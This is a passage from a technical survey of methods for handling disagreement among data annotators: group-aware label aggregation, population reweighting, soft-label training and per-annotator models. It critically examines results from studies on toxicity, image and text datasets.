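The NUTMEG paper tested its method on simulated data, in which the true labels are known. The simulation had 150 annotators, about 80% in a majority group and about 20% in a minority, with five votes on each of 500 examples. The tests varied the share of examples on which the groups truly disagreed and how often annotators answered at random. As real disagreement became more common, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and MACE remained accurate for the majority but increasingly lost the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels.

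The single-truth assumption also distorted estimates of annotators' competence. MACE's estimates correlated with true competence at 0.58, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG's. A developer who used MACE to dismiss unreliable annotators could dismiss careful ones.

The simulation favoured NUTMEG because its artificial annotators behaved exactly as the model assumes, with everyone in a group agreeing except when they answered at random. Even so, small groups required many more votes per example. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five votes per example were enough for 92% accuracy on its labels. When it made up 10%, matching that accuracy would have taken more than 15 votes. If annotators were assigned at random, about a fifth of examples with 15 votes would have none from a 10% minority, so recruiting more minority annotators is more efficient than collecting more votes from everyone.

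Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels for real data and tested them on other annotators' judgements. The labels improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers had grouped annotators by characteristics such as gender, age, race and education, which may matter less than the beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured.

### Modelling bias by group

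Some developers need a single label but want to correct for differences between groups of annotators. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) first looked for such differences in the labels given to comments from Wikipedia discussions. On comments that both groups had labelled, native English speakers chose "toxic" 16.9% of the time and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women chose it 16.4% of the time and men 12.1%.

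GroupAnno estimates both the share of truly toxic comments that each annotator flags and the share of harmless ones that the annotator passes. Each estimate starts from a value based on the annotator's demographic groups and is then adjusted using the annotator's own labels. This is useful when someone has labelled only a few comments. Suppose the starting estimate for the share of toxic comments flagged is 80% and carries as much weight as ten observations. If a new annotator flags two of four toxic comments, the estimate becomes (8 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 71%, instead of the 50% given by those four labels alone.

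GroupAnno estimates these rates and the true labels while training a text classifier. It starts from vote shares and repeats an E-step like the one above, but uses the classifier's prediction from the text as the prior for each comment.

Liu and colleagues tested GroupAnno on two artificial datasets, each with 800 examples, 40 simulated annotators and four votes per example. GroupAnno estimated the groups' rates to within 0.06 and recovered 92.5% and 92.6% of the true labels, compared with 71.6% and 75.1% for majority vote. A similar method that modelled annotators but ignored their groups recovered 91.1% and 91.6%, so most of the gain came from modelling annotators rather than groups.

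The gains from adding groups were also small on real data. On three Wikipedia tasks, classifiers trained with GroupAnno scored 0.3 to 1.1 F1 points higher than classifiers trained with the method without groups. On meeting transcripts, GroupAnno recovered 82.5% of the true labels, compared with 78.6% for majority vote and 82.3% for the best alternatives. Only five people annotated the transcripts, so group effects would be hard to separate from individual habits.

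GroupAnno still assumes that each comment has one true label. If non-native speakers miss an insult because they don't know an idiom, discounting their "not toxic" votes makes the labels more accurate. If they understand the comment but tolerate harsher language, the same correction replaces their standard with other annotators'. The votes alone don't show which case applies. When Liu and colleagues tested whether groups differed in accuracy, they used majority votes as the truth, so an outvoted group would look less accurate in either case.

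### Matching a target population

Survey researchers have long adjusted for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply this to annotators. Each vote from group s gets the weight

w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the target population and S_s is its share of the annotator pool. If the population is half group A and half group B, a pool that is 70% A needs weights of 0.71 for A's votes and 1.67 for B's. The weighted vote share for the contested comment then falls from 0.70 to 0.50, which is what a representative pool would produce on average.

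Weighting each vote by who cast it applies importance weighting to annotators instead of inputs, so it can correct for a change in the labelling rule.

PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) copies labels in proportion to their weights. Suppose six lenient and three strict annotators label each tweet, but the two types are equally common in the population. Each lenient label then has a weight of 0.75 and each strict label a weight of 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR includes each lenient label once and each strict label twice.

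The copies restore the balance but add no new opinions. By the effective sample size formula used earlier, the resulting 12 votes are about as informative as eight independent ones, slightly fewer than the nine the developer collected.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR with simulated annotators, using Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets. For each tweet, they took the share of 12 real annotators who called it offensive, then raised that share for strict simulated annotators and lowered it for lenient ones by 5 to 30 percentage points. They trained RoBERTa models on votes from a balanced pool, from two pools with too many lenient annotators, and from one of those two pools after PAIR's adjustment. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the real share of "offensive" votes.

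For offensive language, the unbalanced pools gave worse calibration as the difference between the two types grew. The adjusted data gave almost the same calibration as the balanced pool. F1 hardly differed between the pools.

The size of the bias helps explain why F1 changed so little. With twice as many lenient as strict annotators, the expected vote share falls by a third of the difference applied to each type. The largest difference, 30 points, lowers the share by only ten points, so the more likely label changes only for tweets that were already close to an even split. Calibration, though, worsens on every tweet whose share changes.

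PAIR did not improve calibration or F1 for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the votes. When Eckman and colleagues repeated the experiment using only tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had labeled hate speech, both measures showed signs of improvement. The simulation had only two types of annotator, and the researchers generated each dataset once, so some differences could be due to chance. A real project would also need to know which characteristics affect the labels, because matching the annotator pool to the population by age does not help if disagreement depends on political views.

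Neither GroupAnno nor PAIR can represent people who are absent from the annotator pool. A missing group has a pool share of zero, which makes PAIR's weight for it undefined. GroupAnno has no votes from which to learn the group's rates. Even if it had an estimate, it would use it only to recover a single true label, not to predict that group's opinion.

Gaps in the annotator pool can also be harder to notice. If the only older annotators are retired teachers, PAIR will give their votes the weight of all older people. The weighted demographic shares will match the population even though most older people's views are still missing.

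### Choosing which experts to combine

The intensive-care study described earlier suggests leaving some experts out of the vote. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants, and another on the majority vote of only those whose grades were "learnable". They considered a consultant's grades learnable if a model trained on some of them predicted the rest with an F1 above 0.7. On the Swiss patients, the model trained on the full vote scored 0.254 and the one trained on the selected vote scored 0.438. The second model also did better than almost every model trained on a single consultant's grades. They concluded that developers should check learnability before seeking a consensus.

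The scoring rule weakens this conclusion. It counted only grade A as correct for half the patients and only grade E for the other half, so the three middle grades were always marked wrong. Giving every patient grade A would have scored 0.5, higher than either vote.

The highly learnable consultants included C2 and C4, whose models correctly gave grade A to more of the surviving patients than any other models did. The selected vote may therefore have done better because it used the extreme grades more often, rather than because it judged severity better.

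Learnability also measures how simple and consistent a consultant's rule is, not whether it is right. A consultant who gave every patient grade C would be perfectly learnable. One who considered subtle combinations of measurements might appear inconsistent when the model has only 60 examples to learn from. With so few cases, an F1 of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance could easily determine which consultants are included in the vote.

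In the later test, which used five hours of grades, the results depended on the cut-offs. With strict cut-offs, learnability correlated at 0.64 with performance on the Swiss patients, and the selected vote again did much better than the full one. With looser cut-offs, the correlation was −0.51 and the selected vote was only slightly better. With 11 consultants, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but these results don't consistently support preferring learnable experts. A fairer test would compare the selected vote with votes by randomly chosen groups of the same size, using recorded severity grades as the standard.

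Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that majority votes, even among selected experts, can erase valid differences. Annotators C2 and C8 both produced highly learnable labels, yet agreement between the models trained on those labels had a kappa of only 0.27.

### When to keep the labels separate

A developer can also train on every vote instead of merging them, so that a comment with five votes appears in the training data five times. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out when this is better than training on the majority vote. In their model, m annotators choose between two labels. The annotators share the same linear boundary between the classes, and their votes are less predictable for examples near it.

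The table shows how the results depend on m when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The labelling model is correct if it describes how an annotator's chance of choosing each label changes with distance from the boundary.

| Property of the trained classifier | Separate votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimated boundary, correct labelling model | Proportional to 1/m | Proportional to 1/√m |
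| Variance of the estimated boundary, wrong labelling model | Does not keep shrinking with m | Proportional to 1/√m |
| Predicted log-odds compared with the true ones | Stay on a similar scale | Grow in proportion to √m |

If the labelling model is correct, going from one annotator to 16 cuts the variance to about a sixteenth when the votes are kept separate, but only to about a quarter when they are combined into a majority vote. A majority vote discards the margin, so nine votes to seven looks the same as 16 to none. Training on majority votes also makes the classifier overconfident. If taking the majority of 16 votes multiplied the log-odds by exactly four, an example that 70% of people call toxic would get a predicted probability of 97%.

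The second row shows the reason to merge labels. If the developer has the wrong model of how annotators make mistakes, adding more votes eventually stops helping when the votes are kept separate, but it continues to improve the majority vote.

Cheng and colleagues found the advantage of separate votes in two image datasets. One has 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 votes each. The other, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 votes for each of 10,000 small photographs. Annotators agreed unanimously on more than 80% of these, and the two methods performed almost equally on the full set. On the 441 photographs where at most 90% of annotators agreed, separate votes gave lower error and better calibration.

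Wei and colleagues reached a more conditional result by assuming that every example has a true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. Their bounds on the error are lower for separate votes when mistakes are common or annotators are few, and lower for merged votes when there are many annotators. Merging three votes helps less when mistakes are more common, cutting an error rate of 20% by almost ten points but a rate of 40% by only five. The bounds describe the worst case, so they may not predict which method does better on a particular dataset.

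Their experiments on real photographs support only part of this. On CIFAR-10H, where errors were rare, merging did better. With 49 votes per photograph, ordinary training reached 81.7% accuracy on majority labels and 80.8% on separate ones. On CIFAR-10N, which has three votes per photograph and an error rate of about 18%, separate labels did slightly better, at 89.8% against 89.5%. Wei and colleagues counted this as a win for separation, but their test across three training methods gave a p-value of 0.708, which is no evidence of a difference. They misread p-values above 0.05 as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis of no difference.

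The two studies' results for CIFAR-10H are compatible because the studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues compared predictions on contested photographs with individual annotators' votes, while Wei and colleagues measured accuracy across the dataset against one label per photograph. Separate votes are more useful for predicting how people's answers will vary, but merged votes can be better for recovering an answer that almost everyone agrees on.

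Neither theory covers groups A and B, whose thresholds draw the boundary in different places. For the comment they disagree on, collecting more separate votes from the original pool brings the target closer to 0.70, and using more votes to decide each majority label brings it closer to 1. If the new pool contains only group B, the correct target is 0.

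## Training on the full spread of labels

In soft-label training, a model learns to reproduce each example's vote shares instead of a single winning label. If 70% of annotators call a comment toxic, the target is 0.70 for "toxic" and 0.30 for "not toxic". This is nearly the same as training on every vote separately, as Cheng and colleagues did, except that their method gives an example with ten votes twice as much weight as an example with five.

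### The loss and its gradient

The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the vote shares and the model's predictions, summed over the labels k:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of votes for label k, and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. For the comment above, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.70. At 0.99, the loss is 1.39. With the hard label "toxic", the losses at those two probabilities are 0.36 and 0.01. Hard labels therefore push a model towards certainty even about comments that annotators disagree on.

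A classifier first computes a score zₖ for each label, called a logit. It then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Because the vote shares add up to 1, substituting this into the loss gives

H(p, q) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ pₖ zₖ

The derivative of the loss with respect to zₖ is qₖ − pₖ. Training moves each logit against this gradient, so it lowers a label's logit when the model gives the label more probability than the annotators did. Suppose the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.90. With the vote shares as the target, the gradient is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20, so training lowers the logit. With the hard label, the gradient is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, so training raises it.

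### Drawing one vote at a time

A developer can also train on hard labels, drawing a new one for each example from its votes at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data). *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that this has the same expected objective as soft-label training. Label k is drawn with probability pₖ and gives a loss of −log qₖ, so the expected loss is −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, which is the soft-label cross-entropy.

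The gradients also agree on average. In the example, the draw is "toxic" 70% of the time, with a gradient of −0.10, and "not toxic" 30% of the time, with a gradient of +0.90. The average is +0.20, as before. Sampling only adds noise, with a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ) for each logit. The variance is 0.21 in the example and zero when the annotators are unanimous.

The proof applies to a model at a given moment in training, so the finished models can still differ. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the two methods on CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with about 50 votes each. The loss against the vote shares was 0.505 with sampling and 0.510 with soft labels, a difference that chance could easily produce. But sampling requires redrawing the labels often. When they kept each drawn label for 50 epochs instead of one, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669, presumably because the model had time to fit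 each label before it changed.

### How to score the predictions

Studies of soft labels use several scores, and these can rank the same models differently.

| Score | How to calculate it | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | One label per example |
| Log-loss (negative log-likelihood) | Average of −log q for the correct label | One label per example |
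| Expected calibration error | Group predictions by confidence, then average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size | One label per example |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences between pₖ and qₖ | Vote shares |
| KL divergence | Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ) | Vote shares |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags. F1 combines the two, so it depends on the labels the model assigns, not on its confidence. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. For the comment with a vote share of 0.70 and a prediction of 0.90, the total variation distance is 0.20 and the KL divergence is 0.15.

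Expected calibration error can be misleading when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of a large pool of annotators calls each of 1,000 comments toxic, and a model gives every comment a 0.60 probability of being toxic. The model matches the pool, so its total variation distance is zero. But the majority label is always "toxic", so the model is always right with a confidence of only 60%. Its calibration error is 40 points, while a model that gave every comment a probability of 1 would have an error of zero. Wright and Augenstein therefore use total variation distance for toxicity.

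Their main measure of uncertainty is the calibrated log-likelihood. Before measuring the log-loss, they divide all the logits by a single number, the temperature, which makes the model more or less confident overall. They choose the temperature on half of the test set, measure the loss on the other half and average over five such splits. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it uses labels from the new setting. A developer without such labels could not make this correction and might get worse results.

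### The original robustness claim

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, introduced CIFAR-10H and used it to argue that soft labels improve models' performance on new data. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people, who sorted photographs into ten classes such as "deer" and "ship". They then trained eight kinds of image network, either on the share of votes each class received or on the original hard labels, and tested them on photographs increasingly unlike the training data. The hardest test, ImageNet-Far, included animals that only loosely fit the classes, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

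| Test set | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Log-loss, hard labels | Log-loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improved accuracy for every network on every test set, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. But it is small compared with the effect of the shift, since accuracy fell between the two test sets by 34.1 points with hard labels and 33.1 points with soft labels. Log-loss improved much more. Soft-label models were nearly as confident as hard-label models when they were right, and far less confident when they were wrong.

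In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues checked whether other ways of softening labels would work as well. They first trained the networks on 50,000 photographs with hard labels, then trained them further on CIFAR-10H. One alternative gave every photograph the average soft label for its class. Another, mixup, blended pairs of photographs and their labels without using any votes. The table gives the log-loss for one network, DenseNet.

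| Labels in the further training | Familiar source, scored against vote shares | Familiar source, scored against original labels | Newly collected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Average vote shares for the class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Vote shares for each photograph | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One sampled vote per epoch | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

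Training DenseNet on vote shares instead of the original labels made it slightly worse on photographs from the familiar source but clearly better on new ones, which supports the claim about robustness. However, class averages gave most of the same benefit, even though they contain no information about which photographs are ambiguous. With PyramidNet, another network, class averages did better on the new photographs than individual vote shares did (0.32 against 0.35, where lower is better). Part of the gain on new inputs therefore seems to come from information about which classes people tend to confuse, or simply from less extreme targets.

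Peterson and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a model. Under a simple attack, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight networks and reduced it for two. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft labels, so soft labels alone are not a defence.

### Better labels or softer labels?

Collecting more votes can also correct mistakes in the original labels. A model trained on the new vote shares may do better because its labels are more often right, rather than because they are soft. Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels with the original labels, so their accuracy results combine the two effects. Corrections probably explain little of the difference, because Wright and Augenstein found that the most popular choice matches the original label for 99.2% of the photographs.

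In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects directly. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and artificial digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, which a model had generated and labelled. About six people per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The majority label from these answers differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the artificial ones.

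The researchers trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels, then tested each against the new human labels. Comparing results for original and majority labels shows the effect of relabelling, and comparing majority and soft labels shows the effect of using soft labels. The table gives both comparisons for LeNet, the most capable of their three small networks, along with the KL divergence from people's answers.

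| Test images | Accuracy gain from relabelling | Accuracy gain from soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.4 points | +1.6 points | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.2 points | +2.9 points | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | +14.8 points | +4.0 points | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | +4.4 points | +4.4 points | 0.905 | 0.479 |

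On MNIST, where few labels changed, relabelling made no real difference, but soft labels still helped. On the unanimous artificial digits, most of the gain came from relabelling, so comparing soft labels with the original ones would have put the benefit of soft labels at nearly 19 points instead of four. Soft labels improved accuracy in this experiment by only a few points, and the images were very simple.

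Other studies that use majority votes as the baseline find gains ranging from none to a few percentage points. On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's models were 86.9% accurate with soft labels, 85.7% with majority labels and 88.2% with mixup. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained models for three tasks. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. They made no significant difference on a politeness dataset or on 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many disputed ones.

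### Calibration against human disagreement

There is stronger evidence that soft labels help a model predict the spread of people's answers. In Pavlovic and colleagues' experiment, soft labels cut the KL divergence on disputed images by 60% for MNIST and 47% for the artificial digits. They made almost no difference on unanimous images, where a soft label is usually the same as a hard one, so an average over all the images would have hidden the effect of disagreement.

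Singh and colleagues found improvements on all three of their datasets.

| Dataset | Votes per example | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, disputed photographs oversampled | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |

All three reductions are statistically significant. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone, and the average of the three is about 20%. They also measured the correlation between the models' uncertainty about each example and how much people disagreed on it. For ChaosNLI, soft labels raised this correlation from 0.13 to 0.28, so the models were still poor at predicting which sentence pairs people would disagree about, even with 100 votes per pair to learn from.

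Soft labels don't always require that many votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller annotation projects by drawing votes from the CIFAR-10H shares. With five votes per photograph, soft labels gave a loss of 0.586 against the full vote shares, compared with 0.728 for majority labels based on all the votes. Sampling one of the five votes per epoch did slightly better than soft labels, with a loss of 0.560, and it also did slightly better with 10, 25 and 50 votes. With only five runs of each, these comparisons suggest an advantage for sampling but don't establish it.

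Results were less encouraging on a real dataset with few votes per post. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained the language model RoBERTa-large to detect hateful or offensive language, using about 42,000 posts with one to five votes each. Soft labels improved calibration slightly and left F1 about the same. The researchers then let the models decline to answer when confidence was low. With accuracy held at 95% on the posts answered, the model trained on majority labels could answer 48% of posts and the soft-label model 32%.

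The way Khurana and colleagues made their soft labels may be part of the reason. They used the softmax method, in which only the margin in votes matters. A post with one "offensive" vote and a post with two "offensive" votes and one "not offensive" both get a target of 73%. The first target is uncertain because too few people voted, and the second because people disagreed. A model trained on both may learn to make uncertain predictions about posts that are clear.

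None of these calibration results comes from a test with new annotators. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested unfamiliar images, but only to see whether a model could detect that they belonged to none of its classes, and they didn't report how models trained on majority labels did on this test.

### New inputs

Wright and Augenstein compared ways of making labels on four tasks, always testing in a different setting from training. The inputs changed in three tasks:

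- For textual entailment, they trained on 800 sentence pairs, mostly from news, with ten votes each, and tested on SNLI's image captions.
- For parts of speech, they trained on 1,000 tweets and tested on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*.
- For image classification, they trained on CIFAR-10H and tested on CINIC-10, which contains 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs.

In the fourth task, toxicity, the comments came from the same source but the annotators changed, from Goyal and colleagues' identity-based pools in training to the unrestricted pool in testing. (One supplementary note gives the opposite direction, but the annotators change either way.)

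Seven of the methods produce soft labels from the votes. Six appeared in the previous section, and the seventh, ZeroBasedSkill, resembles Wawa but fits each annotator's weight by least squares. The eighth method averages their results, which reduces the effect of any extreme estimate. For example, if two of three annotators call a comment toxic, the vote share is 67% and the softmax method gives 73%, while Dawid and Skene's model can give more than 99%. The average of these three is about 80%.

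The table gives macro F1, the average F1 score across classes, followed by the calibrated log-loss (lower is better). Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Training labels | Textual entailment | Parts of speech | Images | Toxicity (new annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60.7; 0.596 | 69.8; 0.712 | 84.4; 0.527 | 68.3; 0.459 |
| Vote shares | 68.3; 0.637 | 68.5; 0.708 | 84.5; 0.488 | 68.9; 0.613 |
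| Softmax | 62.8; 0.601 | 69.8; 1.665 | 84.6; 0.520 | 68.3; 0.448 |
| Wawa | 64.1; 0.624 | 69.4; 0.696 | 84.5; 0.489 | 67.8; 0.548 |
| ZeroBasedSkill | 63.5; 0.629 | 69.0; 0.703 | 84.5; 0.489 | 67.4; 0.546 |
| Dawid and Skene | 61.0; 0.602 | 71.2; 0.730 | 84.5; 0.522 | 71.1; 0.472 |
| GLAD | 62.5; 0.612 | 70.5; 0.697 | 84.5; 0.521 | 60.6; 0.468 |
| MACE | 63.3; 0.601 | 70.4; 0.700 | 84.5; 0.524 | 64.0; 0.467 |
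| Average of the seven | 63.3; 0.595 | 70.1; 0.687 | 84.7; 0.500 | 68.1; 0.440 |

The results give little reason to expect better accuracy on new inputs. Training on vote shares produced the largest gain, almost eight points on textual entailment, but the gain was not statistically significant because scores on that task varied by up to ten points between runs. On part-of-speech tagging, training on vote shares did slightly worse than training on majority votes. On images, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.3 points.

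Peterson and colleagues also tested on CINIC-10, and soft labels improved accuracy there. The difference may be because they trained their networks from scratch, while Wright and Augenstein used a model pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the test photographs. The photographs were therefore not really new to that model, which makes them a weaker test of robustness.

Soft labels helped more with estimating uncertainty, but not reliably. Vote shares reduced the log-loss on images from 0.527 to 0.488, but the softmax method increased it on parts of speech from 0.712 to 1.665. The average of the seven methods was the only soft label that beat majority votes on all four tasks, though the difference on textual entailment was 0.001. Wright and Augenstein recommend it as a safe choice when a developer doesn't know which method suits the task. Their results cover only the new settings, so they don't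 show whether soft labels reduced the drop from the old setting.

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, found that training on disputed examples can even be harmful. They collected five votes on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Using the majority vote as the label, they trained models to detect offensive language on two of these topics and tested them on the third. The last column gives results for models first trained on an older dataset of abusive tweets.

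| Votes on the training tweets | Training tweets | F1 on a new topic | F1 with earlier training on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 600 | 0.719 | 0.747 |
| Four to one | 600 | 0.677 | 0.716 |
| Three to two | 600 | 0.567 | 0.658 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,200 | 0.732 | 0.748 |
| All three kinds | 1,800 | 0.722 | 0.737 |

Training on the 600 unanimous tweets worked about as well as training on all 1,800. Adding the three-to-two tweets to the others lowered F1 by an average of one point across topics. F1 rose by four points on Black Lives Matter, but fell by two on Covid-19 and five on the election. The experiment is good evidence that disputed tweets are less useful than clear ones, but weak evidence that they do harm.

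It is also unclear which tweets Leonardelli and colleagues used for testing. In their example, a model trained on unanimous tweets is also tested on unanimous tweets. If every row worked this way, the test tweets would get harder along with the training tweets, and we could learn little about the effect of training by comparing the rows. Their other results suggest a mixed test set. When training covered all the topics, models trained on unanimous tweets scored 0.847 on unanimous tweets and 0.746 on a mixture. The score for a new topic, 0.719, is much closer to the score on the mixture, and Leonardelli and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar.

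These results don't contradict the case for soft labels, even with a mixed test set. A majority label treats a three-to-two vote as certain, although another five annotators might reverse it. If 60% of a pool would call a tweet offensive, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will call it inoffensive 32% of the time. Soft labels automatically reduce the influence of such close votes. When a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.5, a unanimous "offensive" vote produces a gradient of −0.5, while a three-to-two vote produces only −0.1.

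The disputed tweets contained useful information that would be lost by discarding them. When Leonardelli and colleagues randomly relabeled the tweets on which annotators had split three to two, F1 on familiar topics fell from 0.639 to 0.505 for models trained on these tweets alone. The study didn't test soft labels, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better than leaving the disputed tweets out.

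### New annotators

When the annotator pool changes, the old vote shares are no longer the right target, but soft labels can still limit the loss when the model is wrong. For the comment that 70% of the old pool calls toxic, a soft-label model might give "toxic" a probability of 0.70, while a model trained on majority votes might give it 0.97. If everyone in the new pool considers the comment harmless, both models choose the wrong label, but the log-loss is 1.20 for the first and 3.51 for the second.

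The soft-label model's less confident prediction can raise its loss when the new pool agrees with the old majority. If everyone in the new pool calls the comment toxic, its loss is 0.36, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on the majority label. In this example, the soft-label model has the lower loss unless more than 88% of the new annotators say "toxic". So when annotators change, soft labels should improve log-loss more often than they improve accuracy.

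Wright and Augenstein's toxicity results partly fit this prediction. Compared with majority votes, the average of the seven methods left F1 almost unchanged (68.1 against 68.3) and reduced the log-loss from 0.459 to 0.440, a drop of about twice the typical variation between runs. But plain vote shares, the simplest soft labels, increased the log-loss to 0.613, with large variation between runs. This is a poor result, since a model that gave every comment a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693.

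Vote shares looked much better when judged against the new pool's full spread of votes. By total variation distance, they and the average of the seven were among the methods that stayed closest to it. Wright and Augenstein measured this distance without adjusting the temperature, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, they show that a developer has to decide whether to predict the new pool's verdict or its disagreement.

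The method for turning votes into labels affected F1 far more than whether the labels were hard or soft. MACE scored four points below majority voting and GLAD eight points below, while Dawid and Skene's model scored three points above. Wright and Augenstein attribute the low scores to estimating each annotator's skill. This doesn't explain why Dawid and Skene's model did well, since it also estimates how reliable each annotator is. Perhaps its confusion matrices help because they can describe an annotator who is strict or lenient, which GLAD's single ability score can't.

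That success is also surprising because, in the earlier comparison of labels, the labels from Dawid and Skene's method agreed least often with those from the new pool. This may be because macro F1 gives the toxic and harmless classes equal weight, even though harmless comments are more common. A method that marks more comments as toxic can then score well despite making more errors overall. The ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from only one dataset and one change of pool.

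Pavlovic and colleagues' artificial digits provide a second test, although the researchers didn't present them that way. The original labels came from a model and the new ones from people, so training on one set and testing on the other is an annotator-pool shift. The table shows LeNet's accuracy on the disputed images.

| Training labels | Tested on people's labels | Tested on the model's labels |
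|---|---|---|
| People's majority votes | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| People's soft labels | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| The model's labels | 56.3% | 88.0% |

When the test used the model's labels, training on people's majority votes rather than on those labels lowered the score by 31 points. Soft labels recovered less than three of those points. The gain was similar for the other two networks and for unanimous images, ranging from 1.9 to 3.5 points across all six comparisons. It is therefore probably real, even though each difference is close to the variation between runs. But people and an image-labelling model differ more than two groups of people usually do, and digits are a poor stand-in for comments that offend only some readers.

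A vote share also leaves out information needed to predict how a new pool of annotators would label. A share of 0.70 can mean that 70% of annotators always call the comment toxic and 30% never do, or that every annotator is unsure and says "toxic" 70% of the time. If only the 30% who voted "not toxic" label the test data, the right prediction is 0 in the first case and still 0.70 in the second. The soft label is the same in both cases, so a developer needs a record of who cast each vote to tell them apart.

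## Models that predict each annotator separately

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can train a model to predict whether a particular annotator would call a comment toxic. Each training example consists of the input x, the annotator a, and that annotator's label y. The model estimates P(y|x, a), the annotator's personal labelling rule. If two annotators disagree about a comment, their labels no longer contradict each other, because the two examples have different values of a.

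### How the model knows who is labelling

Few annotators label enough examples to train a model on their labels alone, so these designs share most of the network between annotators. They differ in where the network uses the annotator's identity.

A text classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer, or head, which turns those numbers into a score for each label. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) introduced a design that gives each annotator a separate head on top of a shared encoder. A label from annotator 12 adjusts head 12 and the encoder but not the other heads. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) later tested this method on hate speech.

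Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, compared a minimal version of this idea with a fuller one. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content, such as whether a tweet expresses care, harm or neither. The minimal version adds a learned bias to each score:

z′ₖ = zₖ + bₐ,ₖ

Here zₖ is the shared score for label k, and bₐ,ₖ is annotator a's tendency to choose that label. Suppose there are two labels and the shared model is undecided about a comment. Raising the score for "toxic" by 1 gives that label a probability of 73%, and lowering it by 1 gives 27%. With two labels, the bias terms act as a personal threshold for each annotator, so they cannot represent two people who rank the same comments differently. The fuller version can represent such differences because it gives each annotator separate weights on 256 features of the text.

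Average F1 on individual annotators' labels was 62.6 with no annotator information, 66.8 with the biases and 72.8 with the separate weights. The biases added only 69 numbers and provided about two fifths of the gain. The remaining gain suggests that the annotators also differed in what they paid attention to.

Another design represents each annotator as a learned vector, called an embedding. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add this vector to the model's representation of the text:

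h′ = h + α(x, a) vₐ

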